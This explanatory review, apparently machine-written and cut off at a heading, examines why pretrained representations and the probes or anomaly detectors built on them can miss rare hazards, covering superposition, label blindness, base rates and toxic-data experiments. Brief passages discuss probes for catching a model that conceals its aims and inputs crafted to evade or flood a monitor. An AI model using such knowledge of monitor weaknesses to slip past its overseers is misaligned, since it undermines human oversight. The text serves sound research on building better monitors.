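# Blind spots of pretrained representations for rare safety-critical features

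## What representations, probes and monitors are, and how they miss rare hazards

A monitor is any system that watches another system's inputs, outputs or internal workings and flags cases for someone to act on. Factories use monitors to check photographs of parts, and AI companies use them to check chatbot conversations. Instead of the raw text or image, many monitors use the numbers that a large neural network computes from it while producing some other result. A small classifier or a distance measure then turns those numbers into an alarm. The network learned to compute them from broad, general-purpose data, which may contain very few examples of the hazard the monitor is meant to catch. A monitor that uses only these numbers cannot catch a hazard they leave out. If the numbers do contain the hazard and the monitor still misses it, the fault is in a later step, and the repair is different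 and usually takes less work.

### Pretraining, activations and features

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large, broad dataset before anyone adapts it to a particular task. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Image models can also learn without labels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on images without captions.

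A network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These lists are called the activations, or the representation, of the input. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A large language model computes one such list for every token at every layer, and d is commonly several thousand.

A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as a sentence being in French or a request concerning explosives. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts as a feature any concept that researchers try to measure in the activations or change through them, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the feature affect the model's behaviour. The broader definition is enough for a monitor, which needs only information that a detector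 can read, whether or not the model uses it.

Features often correspond to directions in the space of activations. On that picture the activations h are roughly a sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature in the present input. The picture does not fit everything. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, as Lee and colleagues note. A network can also hold more features than it has dimensions, an idea that researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all stand at right angles, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains why near-right angles may be good enough: only a few features are active at any moment, so they seldom interfere. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned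 list of candidate features.

### Why developers reuse frozen features

Training a large network takes a lot of computation, so developers often leave a trained network's weights unchanged and build on its activations, which are then called frozen features. Siméoni and colleagues stress that several tasks can share one pass of an image through a frozen network, which saves computation. The saving is greater when the task is to monitor the network itself. A chatbot, for example, already computes its activations as it answers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that running a small classifier on such activations takes about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model with similar performance.

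Labels are also scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe a situation that developers of advanced AI may well face, in which they have thousands of examples of good behaviour but only one to three verified examples of bad behaviour. Three examples are too few to train a large network from scratch, but they may be enough to train a classifier with a few thousand weights on features already learned from other data.

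The remaining reason to use probes is that they read a model's internal state. A model that conceals its aims might write nothing suspicious, leaving an output monitor with nothing to find, while its activations might still differ from those of an honest model. Tyagi and Heimersheim treat this as an assumption. It requires the model to form a coherent, detectable representation of its own deceit, and researchers dispute whether models do.

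### Probes and anomaly detectors

A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on a model's activations to detect one property. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum,

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and flags the input when the score s exceeds a threshold t. Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the learned weights and b is a learned constant. To find the weights, the developer collects inputs with and without the property, runs them through the frozen model and adjusts the weights until the scores of the two groups come apart. The simplest recipe takes the average activations of each group and uses the difference between the two averages as the weights. Because text yields one list of activations per token, a probe for whole messages also needs a rule for combining them, such as the average or the value at the last token. The result is tiny by the standards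 of the field. A linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of the hazard. The developer supplies only normal cases, and the detector scores a new input by how far its activations are from those of the normal cases, using one of several distance measures. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a critique of industrial inspection research, calls such detectors "one-class" rather than the usual "unsupervised", because somebody must first pick out the normal images, which is a form of labeling.

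An anomaly detector might catch a hazard that nobody has thought of. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that only a few directions in the activations separate any given kind of unusual input from normal ones, and that normal examples alone cannot reveal which. A probe learns from its labels which directions to ignore, but an anomaly detector has no labels, so it may flag input from a new camera and miss a dangerous request written in ordinary prose. Inputs that differ from a model's or detector's training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues distinguish these from anomalies, which may be rare cases that the training distribution already contained.

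### Three senses of "rare"

A hazard can be rare in the pretraining data, which gives the network few examples from which to learn a feature for it. It can be rare in the detector's labelled data, which gives the developer few examples for setting the detector's weights. It can also be rare in use, making up a small share of the cases the deployed monitor processes.

A hazard can be common in pretraining data and in a probe's training set but rare in use. Messages from chatbot users who are thinking of suicide are one example. Novels, news reports, clinical manuals and online forums discuss suicide at length, so the subject is presumably very common in a language model's pretraining data. A developer can write or generate as many labelled messages as a probe needs and make them half of its training set. Such messages are rare in use, however. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages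 contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, as Cyber Daily reported. The opposite could happen with a flaw specific to a new machine part, which might appear in no pretraining images but in one in ten parts on the day a tool wears out.

Only rarity in pretraining can degrade the features. A shortage of labels degrades the detector trained on those features. When a hazard is rare in use, a larger share of the alarms are false, even if the detector is otherwise sound.

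### Four ways to miss a hazard

Information about a hazard can sit in the activations and still be out of a particular detector's reach. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a measure. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear ones. The usable information that activations Z hold about a property Y is then

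I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error, in logarithmic units, that any member of V can reach without seeing the activations, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest it can reach with them. The same activations can score zero for linear predictors and well above zero for a richer family.

A **missing feature** is one for which the activations carry no information about the hazard that any detector a developer could realistically build could use. For example, a vision model may have lost hairline cracks before the final layer because nothing in pretraining rewarded keeping them. To test for this, a researcher trains a probe on many labelled examples of the hazard and scores it on new ones. Li and colleagues call such a probe an oracle, because a working monitor would seldom have those examples. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring absence from low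 probe accuracy, since the probe may be too weak. If a linear oracle fails, the researcher should therefore also try nonlinear probes and other layers, and check that a specialist can see the hazard in the raw input. Large probes can fit noise, which a run with random labels helps to expose. If the feature is missing, more labels for the same probe won't help. The developer has to train the model further on relevant data, choose another model or give the detector the raw input.

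An **entangled feature** is present but shares directions with more common features, or takes a form that a simple probe cannot read. Suppose the direction of a hazard overlaps that of a harmless, common topic by a tenth. A probe that points along the hazard's direction will then register 1 when the harmless topic is active at strength 10, just as it would for a faint hazard of strength 1. The developer can adjust the weights to avoid one common feature, but not thousands at once. As an example of a form that a simple probe cannot read, suppose the activations record separately whether an inlet valve and an outlet valve are open, and the danger is that exactly one of them is. A linear probe cannot isolate this condition, because if it flags either valve alone and does not flag both shut, it will also flag both open. A sign of entanglement is that a linear probe fails on activations where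 a nonlinear probe succeeds on fresh cases. The main remedy is to use a nonlinear probe, and the alternatives are to try another layer or an SAE. However, a nonlinear probe can have many more parameters. The multilayer probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* has 1,382,147, about 257 times as many as the linear one, and a rare hazard may not supply enough examples to set them.

A **mistrained detector** reads activations that clearly represent the hazard, but it has learned to detect something else from its training examples. When McKenzie and colleagues asked a language model to write examples of high-stakes conversations, the first drafts relied heavily on particular words, so a probe could have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes. They filtered the data to prevent this. The test for this failure is to retrain a probe of the same form, on the same frozen activations, with examples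 of the real target. If the new probe works, the features were not at fault. Retraining with even a few dozen examples from the setting where the probe will be used can help. Anomaly detectors can fail similarly when the relevant direction exists but the distance measure, fitted only to normal cases, lets variation along irrelevant directions hide the signal.

The last failure is the **threshold miss**, in which a detector ranks cases well overall but still misses many hazards in practice. Recall is the share of hazards that a detector flags at a given threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random hazard above a random harmless case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC is also the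 area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate. False-positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of that plot, so a detector could catch no hazards there and still have an AUROC of 0.99. Researchers should therefore measure recall at the false-positive rate that users can tolerate. Low recall there points to a threshold miss only if the overall ranking is good, because the other failures also lower recall. McKenzie and colleagues propose one remedy, a cascade in which a probe that needs little compute screens every case and passes those it is least certain about to a language model that needs more.

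### The base-rate problem

The rarer a hazard is in use, the lower the false-positive rate must be for users to tolerate it. For example, if 100 of a million interactions are hazardous, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless interactions, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are real hazards.

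The share of flags that are real is the detector's precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

with π for the share of hazards among all cases, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. On a test set that is half hazards, the detector above would have a precision of 98.9%. Nothing about the detector has changed between the two figures. Test sets do tend towards the flattering end: in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

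Better recall barely helps, because precision would rise only to 1% even if the detector caught all 100 hazards. For half the flags to be real hazards at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that it still held.

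One hazard in 10,000 is a plausible rate. OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages is five times higher, at 0.05%, and at that rate about 4% of the same detector's flags would be correct. OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

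Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on who has to review them. At five minutes each, the flags in the example would take about 840 hours. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers start to ignore real alerts as well as false ones. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) instead favors having analysts sift through false alarms over missing an attack. A second automatic stage can ease this trade-off. If a second detector with the same rates re-examined every flag, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 81 hazards and about 100 false alarms would remain, a precision of 45%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two detectors that use the same frozen features will probably fail on the same cases, and both will fail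 if the feature they need is missing.

A poor record on rare hazards can therefore have very different causes, from a model that never encoded the property to a sound detector set at the wrong threshold. We need evidence to determine which of the four failures occurs, and under what conditions.

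## Theoretical reasons why training can leave out or blur a rare feature

Theorists have offered three arguments for why pretraining might produce missing or entangled features. First, a network may never learn a feature that would not improve its training score. Second, it may discard information that its training task does not need, which also leaves the feature missing. Third, it may have more features to store than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and they become entangled. The mathematics is fairly simple in each case, but it is harder to establish how closely real networks match the assumptions.

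### A feature that adds nothing to the training score

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, show that a linear probe on pretrained features cannot always match a network trained on the target task alone. This holds even with unlimited data and a pretraining mixture that includes the target task. Their counterexample uses four small distributions over two features. A network that tends to use few features fits the mixture with only one of the two, and a linear probe later fails on two of the four tasks.

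A made-up factory example has the same structure, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A network learns to recognise defective parts from photographs. The parts come from four suppliers, and half of each supplier's parts are defective. Each photograph may show a dark spot, a shiny streak, both or neither, but nothing in it reveals the supplier.

| Supplier | Share of all parts | Defective parts have | Sound parts have |
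|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | spot and streak | neither |
| B | 40% | spot only | streak only |
| C | 10% | spot and streak | spot only |
| D | 10% | spot only | spot and streak |

For suppliers A and B, the spot alone separates defective parts from sound ones. Every part from C and D has a spot, perhaps a screw hole, so only the streak separates defective parts from sound ones. But a streak means that a part from C is defective and a part from D is sound.

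Across all four suppliers, 30% of parts have both the spot and the streak. These are defective parts from A (20% of all parts), defective parts from C (5%) and sound parts from D (5%), so five in six are defective. Another 30% have only the spot, and five in six of those are also defective. Parts without a spot are always sound. Once the network has encoded the spot, the streak therefore adds no information about defects. The rule "a spot means a defect" is right for 90% of parts, and no rule that uses both features does better.

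Suppose the network encodes only the spot, and a developer freezes it and trains a linear probe for supplier C. All of C's parts have the same representation, so the probe is right half the time. The same happens with D. A network trained on C's photographs alone would learn to detect the streak and make no mistakes.

The argument needs one more assumption, because a network that encoded both features would have scored just as well in pretraining. Yang, Zhang and Bottou hypothesize that training deep networks has a sparsity bias, meaning that it tends to settle on few features when more would not reduce the error. They describe the result as an "information saturation bottleneck", in which the network does not learn a new feature because its existing features already supply the same information.

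Yang, Zhang and Bottou prove that, for almost every choice of mixture weights, a feature correlated with the label in one component is also correlated with it in the mixture. Exact cancellation, as between C and D, is therefore exceptional, but the remaining correlation can be very weak. If C supplies 11% of parts and D 9%, the streak becomes informative again, but it adds less than a thousandth of a bit per part (a bit is the information in a fair coin toss), and the best possible accuracy is still 90%. A slight sparsity bias would be enough to leave the streak out.

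A more serious objection is that real data often contain clues to their source. If the photographs showed a supplier's logo, a large network could combine the logo with the streak to classify every part correctly, and it would have to encode the streak to do so. Yang, Zhang and Bottou exclude such cases, noting that a network with unlimited data and no training error already performs perfectly on every component. Their argument therefore applies only where some error remains. Language models always have some error because nobody can predict every next word, but the surrounding text usually contains clues to a passage's source.

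C and D together supply a fifth of the parts, so rarity does not cause the failure here, but it does make such a failure easier. A component's share of the data limits how much learning its features can improve the network's average score, and for a component that makes up one case in 10,000 the limit is very low. The counterexample proves that including a task in the pretraining data does not guarantee that the network will learn its features. Only experiments can establish how often real networks leave such features out. One suggestive finding is that networks trained on the same images from different random starting points learn different subsets of features.

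### Can fine-tuning bring the feature back?

A developer who finds that a frozen network lacks a feature may fine-tune it, which means training all of its weights further on examples of the target task. Yang, Zhang and Bottou argue that this often fails too. They assume that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, from w to w + Δ. The new output f is then approximately

f(x; w + Δ) ≈ f(x; w) + Σⱼ Δⱼ · ∂f(x; w)/∂wⱼ

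The derivatives on the right depend only on the input and the pretrained weights, so they act as a fixed list of features, which theorists call neural tangent kernel features. Fine-tuning sets only the coefficients Δⱼ, as training a linear probe sets only the probe's weights. If no feature in the list helps distinguish a streak, no choice of coefficients will help.

However, this list has one entry for every weight in the network, so it may include information about the streak that the last layer lacks. The argument does not rule this out. The approximation also becomes inaccurate if the weights change a lot.

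*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) studies a multilayer network simple enough to solve exactly, because each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The pretraining task and the target task are each to compute a weighted sum of the inputs, with an angle θ between the two sets of weights. If the network's initial weights are close to zero, pretraining shrinks its features to the single direction that the pretraining task uses, which proves the sparsity bias for this model. A linear probe on the frozen features then has an error of at least sin²θ, however much target data is available, on a scale where 1 is the error from always predicting zero. At 60 degrees, the minimum error is 0.75.

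In this model, full fine-tuning reaches the same error as training from scratch if there are more target examples than input dimensions, so pretraining makes no difference. With fewer examples, the error depends on the angle, and beyond 60 degrees fine-tuning does worse than training from scratch. This fits the more careful version of Yang, Zhang and Bottou's claim, that fine-tuning on *limited* data can hardly recover lost features.

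The developer of a hazard monitor usually has limited data. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 dimensions, the labels contain no noise, the angle is 60 degrees and there are 50 target examples. The formulas of Tahir and colleagues give an error of about 0.77 for the frozen features and 0.95 for fine-tuning or training from scratch. The frozen features do better up to about 250 examples. A developer could therefore be right to use them and still get a poor detector.

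Two-layer nonlinear networks behaved similarly. The error floor rose as Tahir and colleagues removed more of the target task's hidden features from the pretraining task. They also found that pretraining could avoid doing harm if it changed the network's features less thoroughly. How much of a feature is lost therefore depends on how the developer trains the network as well as on the data.

### What a minimal representation discards

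In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) consider anomaly detectors built on networks that learn without labels. Their argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are independent.

Suppose that an input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the training task y₁ depends only on x₁. The network computes a representation z that keeps everything in x relevant to y₁ and otherwise compresses as much as possible. Formally, training minimises

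L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

where β sets how much usefulness counts against compression. Any information about x₂ in z increases the first term. It cannot increase I(z; y₁), because x₂ is independent of the task. Removing it therefore lowers L, and the best representation has I(x₂; z) = 0. It follows that z contains no information about any label that depends only on x₂. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness. They also prove that a developer cannot avoid it by selecting the normal examples according to that label, since filtering on x₂ does not change the distribution of x₁.

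In their example, a network learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph of a face, which it can do by using the shape of the face and ignoring the expression. A map of the image regions that most affected one such network's output showed little response around the mouth and eyebrows. An anomaly detector built on that network could hardly flag an unfamiliar expression. The three authors built a benchmark to look for such failures.

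Under strict label blindness, the feature is completely missing from the activations, which have the same distribution for hazards and harmless cases. Any detector using these activations therefore flags the same share of each. Its AUROC is 0.5, and at a 1% false-positive rate its recall is also 1%.

However, the theorem applies to features that are irrelevant to the training task, whether they are rare or common. Every photograph of a face shows an expression, but a minimal representation can omit it if the training task does not need it. The theorem does not cover a rare hazard that affects the training task when it occurs, because information about that hazard helps with y₁.

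A related result, the No Free Generalization theorem published by Marco Federici and colleagues in 2020, applies to every representation that loses information. If a representation z′ holds less information about the input than another representation z, some label exists that z can help to predict and z′ cannot, so no compressed representation can serve every possible purpose. The label in question may be worthless, though, such as a pattern in the camera's electronic noise, and the theorem doesn't show whether a hazard that matters is among the losses.

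### How little information a rare label contains

Few real properties are exactly independent of a training task. To cover properties that are nearly independent, Yang, Yu and Desell turn to Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error for any predictor with limited information. For a label Y with |Y| possible values and a predictor that is wrong with probability e,

H_b(e) + e · log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(Y) − I(Z; Y)

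H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone sees the activations Z. H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. For a yes/no label, the second term on the left is zero.

Suppose that a label is yes in half of all cases, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and that the activations hold 0.1 bit of information about it. Then H_b(e) must be at least 0.9, so any detector that uses only these activations must have an error rate of at least 32%, compared with 50% for guessing.

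For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the same inequality is almost useless. The label's entropy is only 0.0114 bits, so even if the activations hold no information about the label, the bound requires an error of only 0.1% or more. A detector that always answers "no" has exactly this error, because it is wrong only about the one hazard in 1,000, yet its recall is zero. Whatever the representation contains, the bound stays between 0 and 0.1%, and a detector with an error in that range may catch every hazard or none.

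How much information a detector needs to supply also depends on how rare the hazard is. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate supplies about 0.0055 bits per case, roughly half of what a perfect detector would supply. With an evenly balanced label, 0.0055 bits would leave an error rate of at least 45%, barely better than guessing. Yang, Yu and Desell call mutual information close to zero "approximate label blindness" and infer that detection will be unreliable. That inference holds for balanced labels, but for a rare hazard, researchers have to measure recall and false positives directly.

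### How far real training departs from these assumptions

Real representations are not minimal. Training starts from random weights, and even random networks hold much information that nobody trained them to hold. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a proof that in suitable random networks with one hidden layer, a linear map can read every combination of the form "both A and B", with an error that shrinks as the layer widens. Yang, Yu and Desell rely on the view that deep networks generally discard information their task does not need, but other researchers have disputed this. Even if the last layer does discard such information, earlier layers may keep it, and a developer can attach a probe there.

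The argument is weaker still when pretraining uses labels, and Yang, Yu and Desell state that their theory does not extend to that case. Many image models learn from captions, which often name the make and model of a car. In their tests, a model trained on captioned images did well at spotting unfamiliar car models and foods but poorly with facial expressions, which its captions seldom described in the same terms. Captions can therefore prevent blindness to the categories they name, but not necessarily to other features of the picture.

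Language modelling needs no separate labels, but its training task is unusually broad, because any property of the text that affects which words follow can help the model predict them. A passage about poison continues differently from one about gardening, so the topic cannot be independent of the training task. The theorem is a greater concern for properties that don't affect the words that follow. One example might be whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake, when the text would read the same either way.

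The size of the training data matters too. A subject that accounts for one token in a million still accounts for ten million tokens in a corpus of ten trillion. It barely affects the average training score, but the model has many opportunities to learn about it. Experiments that vary the number of examples can show how many a network needs before it encodes a property.

### When features outnumber dimensions

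So far a feature was either useful to the network or not. Superposition can degrade a useful one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features f into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was

ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

where W is a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, b is a list of constants and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were seldom active, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Rarity thus has two sides: it allows a network to keep more features, but at the price of overlap.

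The Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that any arrangement could achieve. Let the overlap between two directions of length 1 be the absolute value of their inner product, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they lie along the same line. With n directions in d dimensions, where n is larger than d, at least one pair must have an overlap of

μ ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that an arrangement meets the bound only if its directions are spread evenly and every pair overlaps by the same amount. Twelve features can't do this in four dimensions, where at most six lines can all meet at equal angles. The worst overlap must therefore be somewhat higher. Even at an overlap of 0.43, a harmless feature only 2.3 times as strong as a hazard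 could produce the same score on a simple probe.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three colours in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each pair overlaps by one half. When only one colour is present, its direction gives a positive reading and the other two give negative ones. ReLU removes the negative readings, so the reconstruction is exact. But a dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, produces the same two numbers as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds, so no detector can tell them apart from those numbers. If at most two of the three colours are ever present together, every mixture has its own pair of numbers.

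Overlap between features does little damage when few are active, but it can destroy information when many are active at once. This could matter for hazards that consist of an unusual combination of ordinary features, because the network learned an arrangement that works for common combinations, which may not include the dangerous one.

Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, which shows why a linear probe's poor performance does not prove that a feature is missing. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If each is active 1% of the time, a decoder that uses ReLU explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. A monitor's task is easier than this contrast suggests, because it only has to raise an alarm, not reconstruct a value. A probe that flags every case with h above 0.5 misses the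 first feature only when the second is also active. The threshold filters out interference much as ReLU does.

### Why the rarest features may overlap most

The Welch bound limits the worst overlap without indicating which features will have it. To see how frequency matters, suppose that two features are active with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that their directions overlap by μ. Whenever one is active, a linear readout of the other contains an error of μ, or μ² after squaring. Leaving aside the rare cases in which both are active, the average cost in the training score is

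(p₁ + p₂) μ²

If two features are each active in 10% of cases, an overlap of μ between them adds 0.2μ² to the loss. If each is active in 0.1% of cases, it adds 0.002μ², a hundred times less, so the rare pair could overlap ten times as much for the same loss. Overlap between a rare feature and a common one adds 0.101μ², which is still high. The arrangement with the lowest loss therefore separates the common features from everything else and packs the rare ones together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar argument that a frequent feature interferes with more training examples, so the same overlap causes a higher loss.

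A network with too few dimensions for all its features may also drop some of them. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model in which the most important features get their own dimensions, those of intermediate importance share dimensions, and the least important are not stored. In this model, a feature's importance is how heavily its errors count in the training score. A developer of a monitor would weight a rare but fatal hazard heavily, but the training score does not account for the hazard's consequences.

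Two studies of small models found the expected pattern. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the most frequent features had longer vectors and appeared to be nearly at right angles, while less frequent features overlapped more. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examined a model that represented words from natural text in 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words passed a test of linear readability, and the other 4,073 did not. Correlations between words also mattered, because words that often occur together can share directions in a way that helps the model reconstruct them. A word that fails the test may still be detectable with a threshold or a nonlinear probe.

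Overlap between features that hardly affects the training score can still cause many false readings in a monitor. Suppose that a hazard occurs in one case in 10,000 and that its direction overlaps by one half with those of ten harmless topics, each of which occurs in one case in 1,000. One of those topics is then active in about 1% of cases, and each time a probe along the hazard's direction registers half the topic's strength. These false readings outnumber real hazards by about 100 to 1. To separate faint hazards from them, the developer must choose probe weights that avoid all ten topics, so the probe's training set has to include those topics.

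### How much room large models have

The Welch bound is mild at the scale of a real language model. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, it requires an overlap of only about 0.015, and it never exceeds 1/√d, or 0.016, for any number of features. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Geometry therefore doesn't force a large model to give any pair of features a serious overlap.

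Small overlaps can still add up. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with the hazard's direction by 0.015, their contributions total 0.75 when they all have the same sign. With random signs they largely cancel, leaving about 0.1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if n features are spread evenly across d dimensions and are active at random, a simple decoder can identify the active ones almost every time, even when on the order of d/log n are active at once. The decoder is guaranteed to work for every possible combination of active features only up to the order of √d. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, and ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 300 active features in the typical case and 64 in the worst.

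Someone who wants to evade a monitor or flood it with false alarms could search for inputs where the interference from other features all pushes in the same direction. A benchmark of typical inputs does not measure how the monitor performs in this case. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small deliberate changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

Training may not find a clean arrangement of features even when the network has room for one, because overlap between rare features adds very little to the training loss. A wider network can reduce this kind of interference, but it would not help with a feature like the streak in the factory example. The network had room for the streak and left it out because storing it did not lower the loss.

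## Experiments that add or remove data before training

The most direct way to test whether real networks leave out or blur rare features is to train the same network on two versions of a dataset, one with more of a certain kind of material, and then fit the same probe to both. If nothing else differs, a gap between the probes' results comes from the data. These experiments are expensive because each version of the dataset requires pretraining another model, so there are few of them, and most of the models are small.

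### A feature that competes with an easier one

The network in the factory example left out the streak because the spot already gave it nearly the same information. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied a similar situation in real image classifiers in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). One dataset they used, Waterbirds, places birds cut from photographs on new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on a background that matches their type, so a network can do well by relying on the water or trees (the spurious feature) and hardly at all on the bird (the core feature). Networks trained on these images often misclassify waterbirds on land.

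Kirichenko and colleagues froze networks that relied on image backgrounds and retrained only the last layer, in effect a linear probe, on a small set of images where the background no longer predicted the label. The retrained classifiers matched or beat more elaborate methods on the difficult cases. The researchers concluded that networks often learn the core features even when their predictions rely on spurious ones. On this reading, the original networks had sound features but a mistrained last layer.

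Yang, Zhang and Bottou interpret the same experiments as evidence that information was lost. Accuracy still fell from 97% to 94% in one comparison and from 90% to 81% in another, so the error rate roughly doubled in both. Both interpretations are consistent with these results, since a network can learn a core feature but learn it less well than it could have. Because the retrained layer is linear, the lost information may have been missing or only entangled. Every training image also contained a bird, so these experiments concern redundant features more than rare ones.

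### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the amount of data directly. They first used a toy transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with four layers and four-dimensional activations. They trained it on sequences from three simple random processes, each of which can produce four distinct sequences. The network therefore had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, the same crowding as in the earlier Welch bound example. The researchers then reduced the share of data from one process and trained ten networks on each mixture.

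They defined the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature,

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1 that they obtained from linear probes. When one process supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the other features, about 0.8. This is the pattern that the argument about training loss predicts, with rare features bearing more of the overlap. But an overlap of 0.8 is enormous, and the network's common features had it too. Large models have far more room, so the toy result supports the mechanism without indicating how strong it is in practice.

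For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean data came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic data from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the datasets grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

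Li and colleagues used linear probes to classify 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a benchmark of machine-written statements about demographic groups that people had rated for toxicity. They fitted one probe to the last-token activations of each of the 16 attention heads in each of the model's 24 layers. Each head computes part of its layer's output. They trained the probes on four fifths of the texts and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.67 to 1.18, which must be in percentage points.

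Average accuracy rose by about one point, a modest gain for increasing 4chan text from none of the training data to a quarter of it. The average may understate what a developer would gain, because it includes heads that have little to do with toxicity, and the improvement was clearer among the most accurate heads. But with a test set of 1,792 texts, chance could move one head's accuracy by about a point, so the improvement is hard to measure for any single head. Two training runs per mixture also show little about how much the result varies between runs.

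One possible confound is that the model with 4chan text was trained on more text overall, although its score on a general knowledge test was almost the same (31.4% against 31.2%) when models were compared at equal token counts. Another is that 4chan differs from C4 in slang, tone and format as well as in toxicity. A third set of models trained on polite forum posts would have helped to separate these influences.

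Adding toxic data had a much larger effect on steering than on probe accuracy. Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads along the toxicity direction during text generation, and an automated service rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The clean model scored below 20 only at the strongest setting, which raised its error in predicting ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88. A model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 16 at the weakest setting, and its error rose only from 2.62 to 2.65. The benefit for steering shrank when the share of 4chan text exceeded 10%. Steering needs a direction that changes toxicity and little else, whereas a probe needs only a boundary between two groups of examples. The toxic data may therefore have made the toxicity feature considerably more isolated without making a probe much more accurate.

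The clean model already represented toxicity, since adding a lot of toxic text raised the probes' average accuracy by only a point. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement, but they did not try nonlinear probes on the Olmo models, so that explanation rests largely on the toy experiment.

### Removing toxic text

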